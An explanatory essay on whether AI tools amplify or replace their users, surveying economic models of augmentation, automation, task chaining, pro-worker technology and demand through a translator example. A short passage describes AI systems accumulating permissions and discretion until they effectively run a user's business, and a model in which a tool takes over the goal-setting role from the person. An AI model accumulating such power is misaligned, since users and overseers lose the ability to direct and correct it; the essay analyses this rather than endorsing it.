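# Designing AI that amplifies its users' power instead of accumulating its own

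## What does it mean for AI to amplify its user's power?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can amplify its users' power or substitute for the users themselves. In amplification, the system lets users bring about more by their own choices, and the result still depends on what they contribute. Substitution means that the system does what the user used to do, so the result no longer depends on the user. Computer researchers were already drawing this distinction in the 1960s, and economists now use a version of it to ask who gains from new machines. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since in both cases a person sits at a screen and more work gets done.

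A freelance translator might use a drafting tool to turn German contracts and product manuals into English. Her job consists of many tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can perform. She reads the source, looks up terms, drafts, checks figures, asks the client about unclear clauses and signs off the final text. Automation moves a task from a person to a machine. When the tool writes the first draft, it automates drafting, but she may still do everything else. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) points out that reading mammograms is only one of a radiologist's twenty-seven tasks. He and two colleagues analysed 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That analysis predates current language models, which can do much more, but it shows why automating a task is not the same as replacing a worker.

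Economists call two inputs complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. The drafting tool can be both for the same person. It makes her skill at writing routine sentences nearly worthless, but may make her knowledge of contract law more valuable, because she can now apply it to four contracts a day instead of one. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) builds a formal model on this distinction between carrying out work and judging what to do.

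Tools also differ in how much they need the user. An assistant is an AI system that works only with a user who directs it and takes part in the work. For example, a translator chooses the tone and accepts or rewrites the wordings the tool proposes. An autonomous agent receives a goal, such as putting a manual into English and sending it to the client, and does the work by itself. However, a forum post on large language models, *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, uses "assistant" to mean almost the opposite, a person-like helper to whom the user hands over the whole job.

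### What a user's power consists of

A user's power is the ability to bring about what they choose, which requires that the outcome be achievable and that their choice affect it. If the translator wants a deliberately vague clause to stay vague in English, and the tool keeps it vague because she asked, she has exercised power over the text. She has no such power if the tool would have produced the same text for any user, however good the text is. Some researchers formalize this idea as empowerment, which measures in bits how much an actor's choices can influence the future. Whether a tool amplifies its user's power also depends on who counts as the user. A client who buys the tool and drops the translator can now get an English contract at will, so the same product amplifies the client's power and replaces the translator.

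The translator's output, her contribution to the result, her ability to work without AI and her bargaining position can each rise or fall independently. Her output, meaning how much she delivers and how good it is, is the easiest to see.

A user's contribution is the part of the result that depends on her. One way to check it is to compare what different users produce with the same tool. *AI as Cognitive Amplifier* (An, 2025), a position paper that draws on An's work training professionals, describes a senior and a junior data analyst who gave the same tool similar prompts. The senior analyst's report was insightful, while the junior's was plausible but generic. A trainer's own observations cannot establish how large such differences are, but the comparison is the right one to make, because the user still matters if results vary with the user. An also discusses a proposed measure of augmentation,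 the ratio of the mental work a machine does to the mental work a person does. The ratio is zero when the person works unaided and undefined when the machine does everything, since nobody is then left to augment. Between those extremes it is a poor guide to augmentation because it rises without limit as the person's share shrinks. A very high value may describe a translator who is about to become unnecessary.

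*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* presents a harder case. It proposes training AI to predict what users would have produced themselves with more time or resources. Its author drafted the post this way, giving a model past writing and a rough outline, then combining several of its drafts, editing heavily and writing some parts from scratch. The author clearly contributed to that post. But a sufficiently good prediction would reflect a user's taste without the user taking part at all, and it is not obvious that this should still be called amplification.

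Independent ability is what the translator can do without the tool. Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) classifies tools only by how they affect this ability. A tool is "complementary" if users gain competence that they keep after the tool is gone, and "competitive" if continued use makes them more dependent on it and less competent without it. (In economics, "complement" is a different concept, concerning value rather than learning.) The standard contrast is between a map, which leaves its reader knowing the area, and satellite navigation, which gives directions but hides how it chose them. A drafting tool that shows the precedents behind each term is closer to the map.

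The translator's bargaining position is her ability to insist on her rates, her deadlines and a say in how the work is done. Brynjolfsson explains it with the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which deals with agreements that cannot provide for every eventuality. Whoever controls an asset that the other side cannot do without can command a higher income and a voice in decisions. Knowledge in a person's head is such an asset, because nobody else can own it. Once the same knowledge is stored in a database or a model, a company can own, copy and sell it. The translator's knowledge of how one client names its machine parts belongs to her only until the tool has stored enough of her corrections.

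Now suppose that she used to translate 2,500 words a day at ten cents a word, and that a new version of the tool translates whole documents, so that she only has to press "approve". She now delivers 10,000 words a day, and a productivity statistic would show only this fourfold gain in output. Her contribution has fallen, because she changes perhaps one sentence in a hundred and a stranger would deliver nearly the same text. Her independent ability also falls over the years, because she stops drafting. And since the agency that employs her can find many people to press the button, it cuts the rate to two cents a word. She now earns $200 a day, down from $250.

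Other combinations are possible. A translator can keep all her skills and still lose bargaining position because her rivals have bought the same tool. Another can closely direct each sentence the tool writes and, after some years, be unable to draft one herself.

### Power that goes to the AI system or its provider

Some of the power users lose disappears, as when they forget a skill, but some can pass to the AI system. A system accumulates power of its own when it gains resources, permissions or discretion. Resources include money, data and computing capacity. Permissions are rights to act, such as reading the translator's mail, sending files to her clients or issuing invoices. Discretion is what the system can decide without asking anyone, such as which of two readings of a clause is correct. A system can gain all of these without seeking power. A busy translator may grant one permission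 after another because each saves her ten minutes, and end up with a system that runs her business.

Krakauer works out an extreme version of this, in which a person and a tool can exchange the role of "agent", the party that sets the goal. They do so when the goal is uncertain, the tool is at least as good as the person at remembering and carrying out steps, and the tool is better at choosing what to pursue and how. The person then becomes the tool's instrument. To take the role back, the person would have to rebuild the tool's model of the problem in their own mind, which is impossible if that model is very large. The derivation assumes that the role goes to whichever party reaches the goal soonest. In practice, contracts, professional liability and the power to switch a system off also determine who decides, and the result does not establish how well those would hold.

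The provider, the company that builds or runs the system, can gain power even when the system has hardly any permissions. If the translator cannot work without the tool, its provider can raise the subscription price, change the terms or use what it learned from her corrections to serve her competitors. Conversely, a system on her own computer may have wide discretion while no provider profits from her dependence. Limits on what the system may do unasked would help with excessive discretion but not with the subscription price. To protect herself against a price increase, she needs another tool to switch to or the ability to work without one.

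### From symbiosis to the Turing Trap

The idea of a working partnership between people and computers goes back at least to Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs. He once needed several hours to put six sets of measurements into comparable form, then a few seconds to see what they meant. He was also embarrassed to find that he chose what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He admitted that one man's diary is thin evidence, but it explains why he proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while machines do the routine work between decisions. Automating that work would amplify scientists' power by widening what they could choose to attempt.

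Licklider contrasted this with systems that were meant to be fully automatic but fell short. Their human operators mostly do whatever the engineers could not automate, and are "there more to help than to be helped". The translator with the approve button is in a similar position. Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He guessed that people would have about fifteen years to use the symbiosis before machines could do much thinking by themselves, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

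Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined this aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). Augmenting human intellect, he wrote, means increasing a person's capability "to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to find solutions. His example was an architect at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect tries out an excavation in a hillside, moves the whole building five feet and asks for the view from the road. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with tools, language and working methods. The user's skill counts because training is part of that system. But his definition covers capability with the tools in place and leaves open what the architect could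 do without the clerk, which Krakauer's distinction addresses.

Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, gave the idea its popular form when he called the computer a bicycle for the mind. He drew on a 1973 *Scientific American* article about the efficiency of locomotion, in which, as he told it, a human on a bicycle easily beat the condor, the most efficient animal. *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* (2022) points out that the condor was not on the magazine's list. Jobs was using the phrase by 1980, and *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as 'bicycles for the mind'* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011) recounts how Apple briefly tried to rename the Macintosh project "Bicycle". The comparison suits amplification well because a bicycle multiplies the rider's effort, goes where the rider steers and stops when the rider stops, but it fits an autonomous agent much less well.

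Brynjolfsson's essay "The Turing Trap" moved the discussion from capability to bargaining power. Its title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine's answers can pass for a human's. The more closely machines replicate what people already do, the better they substitute for labour, and the less workers can demand. The wealth of a fully automated economy could in principle still be shared widely, but the recipients would depend on decisions by those who control the technology, and would be poorly placed to resist if the sharing stopped. The trap is an equilibrium in which people without power have no way to improve their situation. When AI instead lets people do things they never could before, they remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power.

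Brynjolfsson also holds that imitating humans is the less valuable aim. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, he argues, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. Yet researchers like imitation because a human example proves the task is possible, and managers like it because swapping a machine into an existing task is simpler than redesigning a business. As evidence that technology can augment workers instead of replacing them, he cites median wages, which have grown more than tenfold since 1820. Two centuries of mechanization were therefore compatible with much higher wages, but the figure alone can't separate the effects of machines that augmented workers from those of machines that replaced them. He also warns that newer technologies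 may have different effects.

His word "augmentation" is close to amplification as defined above. Experimenters often use "human augmentation" to mean only that a person performs better with AI than alone. The translator with the approve button would meet that weaker definition.

Amplification now has backers in economics, the AI industry and universities. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, in *Building pro-worker AI*, call for technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, describes collaboration between people and AI as a founding emphasis, and in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* it commits to interfaces that let people's judgment continuously influence the AI's work. According to the company's *Interaction Models*, people often drop out of the work "because the interface has no room for them". Stanford HAI, a university institute, has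 adopted the principle that AI should augment people rather than replace them. Pattie Maes and her group at the MIT Media Lab design systems to support memory, learning and critical thinking, according to MIT Better World's *Rather than simply making machines smarter*.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the contrast between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague" and "empirically undertested". It is also unclear whether people will always have something to contribute. Licklider himself expected people and computers to work together for a fairly long time, but not permanently.

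## When does a better tool make its user's work worth more?

A better tool raises the value of what its user still has to contribute and lowers the value of what the tool can now do itself. Two recent economic models describe how these effects balance. One separates skill at carrying out work from judgment about what to do, and the other tracks a worker's hours as machines take over parts of a job. In both, partial automation can make a person's work worth much more, as long as the result still needs something only a person supplies.

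### The bicycle model

Agrawal and colleagues named their model after Jobs's "bicycle for the mind." In it, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds, like a translator revising a manual. In each round, there is a probability γ (gamma) that she notices something worth improving, such as a safety warning that readers could misunderstand. If she does, she fixes it and gains M, the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. She stops the first time she notices nothing.

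Let V be the value she expects from the whole process. With probability γ she gains M and then faces the same process again, so V = γ(M + V), which gives V = γM/(1 − γ). She can expect to make γ/(1 − γ) improvements, which is one if γ is 0.5 and four if γ is 0.8.

If a tool doubles her M from 1 to 2, V rises from 1 to 2 when her γ is 0.5, and from 4 to 8 when it is 0.8. The gap between the two cases grows from 3 to 6, although the ratio stays at four to one. Agrawal and colleagues call the ability to notice improvements opportunity judgment. In their model it always complements the tool, because a higher M raises the value of every improvement the user finds.

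A better tool does less for the value of implementation skill, meaning how much a person achieves with each unit of effort. Agrawal and colleagues define a cognitive tool as one that makes success more likely or easier at any level of effort and also lowers the return to further effort. Users therefore work less and still gain more. In the version they solve explicitly, a tool of quality θ (theta) saves a worker of skill s exactly θ/s units of effort. A translator with half the skill saves twice as much effort, since she would have needed twice as much to do what the tool now does. The success rate in that version does not change, and the whole gain is saved effort.

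Payoff judgment is the ability to decide what to do with a result. A doctor who receives a more accurate diagnosis benefits little if she cannot tell which treatment it calls for. This ability is useful only when the implementation succeeds, so a tool makes it more valuable only if the success rate goes up. Suppose 60 per cent of a translator's attempts at difficult clauses succeed without a tool. If the tool raises this to 80 per cent, she has more good drafts to apply her judgment to. But she may relax so much when using the tool that only 50 per cent succeed. She can still be better off overall because she saves so much effort, but her payoff judgment is worth less than it was without the tool.

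Few experiments measure these abilities separately. Agrawal and colleagues discuss one by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition access to ChatGPT. Weaker debaters improved in clarity, and stronger ones in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. This fits the model if clarity reflects implementation and the other scores reflect judgment, but that classification came after the experiment, which did not test it.

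### Why inequality may fall and then rise

The model also predicts how a tool changes the gap between its users. Suppose one translator gains 3 from each improvement and expects to find two, while another gains 1 and expects to find one. Their work is worth 6 and 1. If a tool does the implementation for both, so that each gains 4 per improvement, their work is worth 8 and 4, and the gap shrinks from 5 to 4. If a much better tool raises the gain to 10 per improvement, their work is worth 20 and 10, and the gap grows to 10. The gap shrinks at first mainly because the tool removes the difference in implementation skill, but after that, a better tool only multiplies the difference in judgment.

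Agrawal and colleagues derive this U-shape for the variance of wages. The variance falls at first only if workers differ enough in implementation skill compared with opportunity judgment. If they differ only in judgment, it rises from the start. The later rise requires that workers also differ in judgment. The explicit formula also produces a rise when everyone's judgment is equal, but only at tool qualities for which it assigns the least skilled workers negative effort.

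The economists use the U-shape to reconcile two bodies of evidence. Computers increased wage inequality, whereas AI has so far mostly narrowed differences in productivity within workplaces. AI might therefore still be in its equalizing phase. But the same evidence would also fit a future in which the gap never reopens because the tools come to supply the judgment as well. Whether the gap grows also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. In the example above, the ratio between the two translators falls from 6:1 to 2:1 and stays there, while the absolute gap more than doubles.

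*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models workers who each have two tasks and use a machine only for a task it does better than they do. In this model too, the effect on inequality changes direction as the machine becomes more capable, so the reversal does not depend on the bicycle model's particular formulas.

### O-ring automation and the last bottleneck

A machine can also help by giving its user more time for other tasks. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin the whole. Many products are like this. For example, a well-written contract is worth nothing if the liability cap is wrong by a factor of ten. The name comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, which refers to the faulty seal that caused the Challenger disaster.

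This example simplifies the model. A translator has six hours for three tasks: drafting, checking terminology and settling unclear clauses with the client. Each hour adds one unit of quality to a task, and output is the product of the three qualities, so she does best by spending two hours on each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A machine then takes over drafting at quality 1, half as good as hers. She now has three hours for each of the other tasks, and output rises to 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 despite the worse draft. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In this example, output rises as long as the quality of the machine's draft is above 8/9.

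The table extends the example to better machines and to more tasks, ignoring what the machines cost.

| Tasks the machine does | Her hours per remaining task | Output with machine quality 1 | Output with machine quality 2 | Output with machine quality 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One | 3 | 9 | 18 | 63 |
| Two | 6 | 6 | 24 | 294 |
| All three | none left | 1 | 8 | 343 |

With a machine of quality 2, output is highest when she spends all six hours on the unclear clauses. If the machine did those too, output would drop from 24 to 8. The clauses are a bottleneck task, meaning their quality limits the value of the whole product, and each improvement in the machine's other work makes her work on them more valuable. But at quality 7, the machine handles the clauses better than she can in six hours, and output is highest without her.

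Her position weakens before that point. As machine quality rises from 4 to 5, output with her on the last task rises from 96 to 150, while output without her rises from 64 to 125. The firm would therefore lose less by dropping her, 25 instead of 32, even though her measured productivity has risen. Gans warns more generally in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution can grow more valuable while the firm's alternative to her also improves, and the effect on her wage becomes harder to predict.

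Higher output does not always make her time more valuable either. Without a machine, a seventh hour would add 4.7 units of output. After a machine of quality 1 takes over drafting, the same hour would add only 3.25 units, but with a machine of quality 2 it would add 6.5. Gans and Goldfarb accordingly find that labour income can rise under partial automation, but not that it always does.

Firms also have a particular reason to go after the last task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines an investment of $10 million that would automate one task. If nineteen others remain, the firm still has to employ somebody. If none remain, it saves the entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job consists mostly of one task, than about management consultants, whose job has many tasks that depend on one another. A commenter on the essay drew the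 uncomfortable conclusion for the consultants, who may become more and more valuable until, quite suddenly, they are not. (How many people firms employ along the way also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.)

The same break appears in models of whole economies. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it. In his lecture slides, the economist David Autor asks whether anyone would miss us if we all decided not to go to work today. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) presents a model in which we would be missed as long as some tasks need people, and what an additional worker adds grows as fast as the economy. Once computers in the model can do every task, there is still plenty of work, but none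 of it needs people. An additional worker then only saves the computing power that would otherwise have done the job, and that saving stays constant however large the economy becomes.

### When a person loses a task she does better

In the O-ring example, the translator keeps a task as long as the product is better when she does it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why a firm may hand such a task to AI anyway. Somebody has to check the output when an AI system does a single task, but one check at the end may be enough when it does several in a row. In their example, a data scientist's AI system finds the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report, and she reads only the report.

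Suppose that each check takes 30 minutes, that the AI gets each of these three tasks right 90 per cent of the time, and that it has to start over after a failure. Having the AI do one task then takes 30/0.9, or about 33 minutes of her time on average. She can build the analysis by hand in 20 minutes, so she should do that task if it stands alone. But her work would interrupt the AI's and create a second check, for a total of 33 + 20 + 33, or roughly 87 minutes. Leaving all three tasks to the AI, with a single check, takes 30/0.9³, or about 41 minutes. The firm therefore gives the AI a task that the person does better, because stopping to let her do it would take too much time.

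If the AI succeeded at each task only half the time, the full chain would take 240 minutes and the interrupted version 140, so the data scientist would keep doing the analysis herself. Improvements in AI may thus change little for a while and then shift several tasks to AI at once. A skill used at the beginning or end of a project is safer than an equal skill used between two tasks that AI does well. After the switch, she would only check the AI's work, and Demirer and colleagues note that the firm might hire someone less skilled to do that.

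The arithmetic is right only if the final check catches every failure. A polished report can be based on the wrong data, and a person who did not choose the data may be unable to tell. When such errors get through, chaining costs more and her work in the middle is worth more than the firm calculated.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use Anthropic's AI with lists of the tasks in each occupation. They used a language model to put the tasks in order, and also used business processes whose order practitioners had documented. In both datasets, AI did consecutive tasks far more often than expected by chance. Among similar tasks, AI was also more likely to do those whose neighbouring tasks it did. This is good evidence that the order of work matters, though it does not show how often AI took over a task that a person was better at.

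### Who does the work that is left

The remaining work may be worth more without benefiting the person who used to do the job. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the outcome depends on whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. Removing the simple tasks makes the job demand more expertise, so fewer people qualify, while removing the difficult ones lets many more people do what is left.

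The main example in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) is two office jobs that computers changed in opposite ways. Both had involved a lot of routine work. Accounting clerk positions became more valuable but fewer, with wages rising by 39 per cent and employment falling by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent, while their employment rose by 175 per cent. These figures describe occupations, so they cannot show what happened to individual clerks.

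Firms can also divide the remaining tasks differently. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes a hospital where AI has begun to read images. The hospital could create one broad role that combines consulting with physicians and supervising the AI, or give each task to a separate specialist. A radiologist who is good at consulting would gain from either arrangement only if her job included consulting. In the paper, a job's wage reflects its most expert task, so pay depends on whether that task stays in the job when the firm regroups tasks.

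In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model AI that helps people but automates none of their tasks. In one of their two models, using AI takes special expertise. When more people have that expertise, better AI raises productivity more and inequality less. In the other, AI tools change which tasks people can do, and workers move to wherever wages are best. Productivity then depends heavily on tasks that too few people can do, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks.

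Even a tool that automates nothing can affect its users in different ways. If it lets more people do a task that few could do before, such as translating patent claims, it relieves a bottleneck and benefits everyone who depends on those translations. But the patent translators who could already do the task now have competition. The bicycle and O-ring models, which cover one worker at a time, leave this out.

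### Does judgment stay human?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb conclude from the bicycle model that better tools may make full automation less attractive. They assume that an automated system needs its judgment fixed before the work begins and so finds fewer improvements than a person would. Because these losses compound, the expected number of improvements is four for a person with a γ of 0.8 but only 1.5 for a machine with a γ of 0.6. The machine would have to gain almost 2.7 times as much from each improvement to match the person's total. A better tool widens this gap by increasing what the person gains from each of the four.

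But this comparison applies tool improvements only to the person, when the same advances in AI would normally make the automated system better at implementation too. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the machine's judgment can equal a person's but never exceed it. A machine with a γ of 0.88 would be expected to make more than seven improvements, compared with the person's four, and the compounding would then favor the machine.

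Their assumption fits a program with fixed rules better than current AI, and in the same paper they write that generative AI provides aspects of both types of judgment. Autor contrasts conventional computing, which follows explicit rules, with AI, which can learn from examples what people know but cannot fully put into words. Economists once drew a similar line between routine work, which machines could do, and non-routine work, which machines could not. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* points out that this line has collapsed, and recommends assuming that technology will keep taking over tasks, gradually and unpredictably.

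The bicycle formula can roughly show what would happen if tools could detect improvements as well as people do, though Agrawal and colleagues hold γ constant when the tool arrives. Suppose a tool detects an improvement with probability 0.8 each round, so it would make four improvements by itself. If its users notice only what it has already detected, a translator with a γ of 0.5 and one with a γ of 0.8 both end up with four, so the tool has replaced their judgment.

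If each translator overlooks different things from the tool, an improvement goes unfound only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of finding an improvement rises to 0.9 for the first translator and 0.96 for the second, who can then expect nine and twenty-four improvements respectively. These figures are large partly because the simple model has an unlimited supply of opportunities, whereas in the full version they become rarer with each round. Still, a person's judgment can remain valuable after AI has matched it, as long as the person notices things that the AI does not. How long that lasts is an empirical question that the models cannot settle.

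Past experience gives some reason to expect it to last a while. AT&T took nearly a hundred years to fully automate telephone switching, according to research that Agrawal and colleagues cite. But that change depended on machinery and organization, and software spreads faster. Radiology is a more relevant case. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* points out that diagnosis takes up only a minority of radiologists' time, which in the O-ring model would explain why AI has not replaced them.

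Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist quoted by Willison (2025), doubts that this explanation is complete. As far as he can tell, nobody has identified a single task at which radiologists beat AI, yet AI has augmented them instead of replacing them. He suggests that jobs may not break down into a full list of tasks. People find it hard to write such a list for their own job, even though they can easily imagine one for somebody else's. If he is right, nobody can say in advance which task is the last bottleneck. Workers may then be safer from replacement than a list of tasks implies, but neither they nor their employers could tell when that was about to change.

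People also have to acquire judgment, but the bicycle model treats judgment and implementation skill as separate abilities that workers already have. Autor asks whether people can gain judgment without the "grunt work" that AI increasingly does for them. A translator may notice an ambiguous warning because she spent years drafting warnings herself. If so, a tool that makes her judgment more valuable today could leave fewer people with that judgment in twenty years.

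## Is an AI tool good or bad for workers in itself, or does the economy decide?

A tool's design mostly determines whether its users still need expertise. How many of them find work and how much they earn also depend on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper. The same translation tool could double the number of translators in one market and cut it by more than a quarter in another. Economists therefore disagree about whether it makes sense to call any tool good for workers.

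*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) makes the fullest case for doing so. It defines pro-worker technologies as those "that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Expertise here means know-how for a particular task, and it earns a high wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards in the US earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both prevent collisions. Almost anyone can become a crossing guard after one to three days of training, whereas a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

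### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five types of technology, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | May rise or fall | Hardly changes | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Hardly changes | Unclear |
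| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics require new kinds of wiring | Rises | Rises | Yes |

A tool that only makes electricians faster is not clearly good for them, because they earn less if the price of installing cable falls faster than their output rises. But workers do not object to all automation. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them labour, but resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023, because it threatened to make storytelling itself cheap.

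In this scheme, only creating new tasks is "unambiguously" pro-worker. For example, few people could plan a fibre-optic network before such networks existed, so the first people who learned to do it didn't take work from anyone. Research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

However, the verdict is partly true by definition, because a technology gets the top rating only if its new tasks turn out to need scarce expertise, which is hard to know beforehand. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but the three economists consider these closer to "more work" than "new work" because the expertise was already abundant or easy to acquire. The new tasks may also go to people other than the displaced workers. After 1980, automation in the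 US displaced mainly production and clerical work, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required far more education.

### Aircraft mechanics and patent examiners

To show how design matters, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, also called aviation maintenance technicians (AMTs). The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors to guide untrained workers through each repair. The AMT Assistant analyses photographs and test data that a trained mechanic uploads, recommends further tests and fills in the paperwork. It also generates practice cases. AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then supports them on the job.

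With the Automator, the work requires less training, so wages fall even if airlines hire more people. The Assistant helps mechanics with rare and complicated faults, but it also lets novices do work that only senior mechanics used to do. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore rate it as close to pro-worker, though it leaves some workers worse off. They fully approve only of Liftoff, because its users would compete with hardly any existing spacecraft mechanics.

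But Liftoff's rating depends as much on the space industry as on its design. If rocket launches stopped growing, the same software would train people for jobs that don't exist. The Automator's rating depends less on the economy, because airlines wouldn't pay extra for expertise they don't need, however high the demand for repairs.

A real tool is harder to classify. The US patent office began adding AI to its search software in 2021, with a feature called More Like This. An examiner marks a relevant document and the system finds others with related ideas, even if they use different words. Before this, examiners could spend a full day going through thousands of documents for one application. By June 2024, almost 80 per cent of examiners had used at least one AI search feature.

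Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call More Like This pro-worker. If examiners use it to make comparisons that weren't feasible before, their expertise becomes more valuable, but if they only do their existing tasks faster, it may just save labour. The same software can lead to either outcome, depending on what the office asks its examiners to do with the time it saves.

Empowerment Companion is an app that gives low-paid cleaners instructions and checks by camera that they have finished a job, with the aim of making them more independent. Amazon Flex uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss low-paid delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps are technically similar, and say they cannot predict whether employers will end up using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses the Flex app.

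### Whose expertise becomes more valuable?

Gans, a co-author of the bicycle and O-ring models, sees a paradox in the definition of "pro-worker". A tool that expands what workers can do will usually make their expertise less scarce, and expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Education has the same effect. When few people could read and write, those few did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. Gans doubts that anybody would call schooling bad for workers, yet under the five types it would count as a technology with unclear effects.

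Acemoglu and colleagues can fairly reply that "unclear" does not mean "bad". They say in a note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" are not always synonymous, so they can consistently favour universal schooling while accepting that it ended the premium that literate workers earned. Capability and value can also rise together for a time, when demand for a new kind of expertise grows faster than supply. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and in 2024 the US had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000.

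Still, the definition doesn't specify whose expertise should become more valuable. Ride-hailing apps removed the need for drivers to know a city's streets. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the US rose from about 289,000 to 780,000, while their average income fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for the whole economy. Acemoglu and colleagues don't count ride-hailing as pro-worker, but the drivers' combined earnings more than doubled relative to the average income. The apps hurt existing taxi drivers but helped many newcomers, who presumably preferred the work to their alternatives.

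In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) had already made this point against Brynjolfsson, who holds that researchers, managers and policymakers have too much incentive to automate. They reply that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation", so the effect on inequality depends mainly on whose tasks the machine takes over. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, they add that automating a rare, well-paid skill can open opportunities for everyone else, whereas augmenting the few people who have such a skill can increase inequality.

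This is a strong argument against judging tools by whether they imitate people, but it only works while the other workers still have a task of their own. Navigation software augmented people who could drive but did not know the streets, and driverless taxis now threaten to take over the driving as well. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, automation also reduces labour's share of income in an industry, even when some of its workers gain.

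### How much more do people buy?

Tadepalli (2026) goes further than Gans and argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that the economy determines how AI affects workers. Fertilizer makes each farm worker more productive without automating any of the work. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Conversely, automation can create jobs if lower prices bring in enough new customers.

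Bessen (2019) gives a simple model of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. In a competitive market, the price of a product is p = w/A, the wage divided by each worker's output. If customers buy the quantity D(p) at that price, the industry employs L = D(p)/A workers. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. When output per worker rises by one per cent, employment changes by about ε − 1 per cent, so jobs increase if ε is above 1 and decrease if it is below 1.

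Suppose that 100 translators each translate 2,500 words a day at ten cents a word and earn $250. A tool doubles their output to 5,000 words, and competition halves the price to five cents, so a full day's work still pays $250. If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 2, customers buy four times as many words, a million a day, and the market needs 200 translators. If ε is 0.5, customers buy only about 1.4 times as many words, which 71 translators can supply.

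A second tool also doubles output, but lets people without training do the work for $150 a day. The price then falls to three cents. The table shows employment with each tool, assuming wages stay at these levels, the tools cost nothing, and elasticity is the same at every price.

| Elasticity of demand | Jobs before | Jobs with the first tool, at $250 a day | Jobs with the second tool, at $150 a day |
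|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 556 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 71 | 91 |

Tadepalli is right about the number of jobs, which no one could predict by inspecting the first tool. But the second tool lowers pay at every elasticity of demand because its design removes the need for expertise. It also creates more jobs than the first, so the tool that is better for employment can be worse for the people who had the jobs. The first tool amplifies what each user can do, but 29 of them lose their work when demand is inelastic.

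Elasticity also changes over time, so a tool that is good for workers in a young industry may be bad for them in a mature one. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. Bessen explains that most people will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Once people have cloth for most uses, further price cuts barely increase sales. US textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade caused some of that decline.

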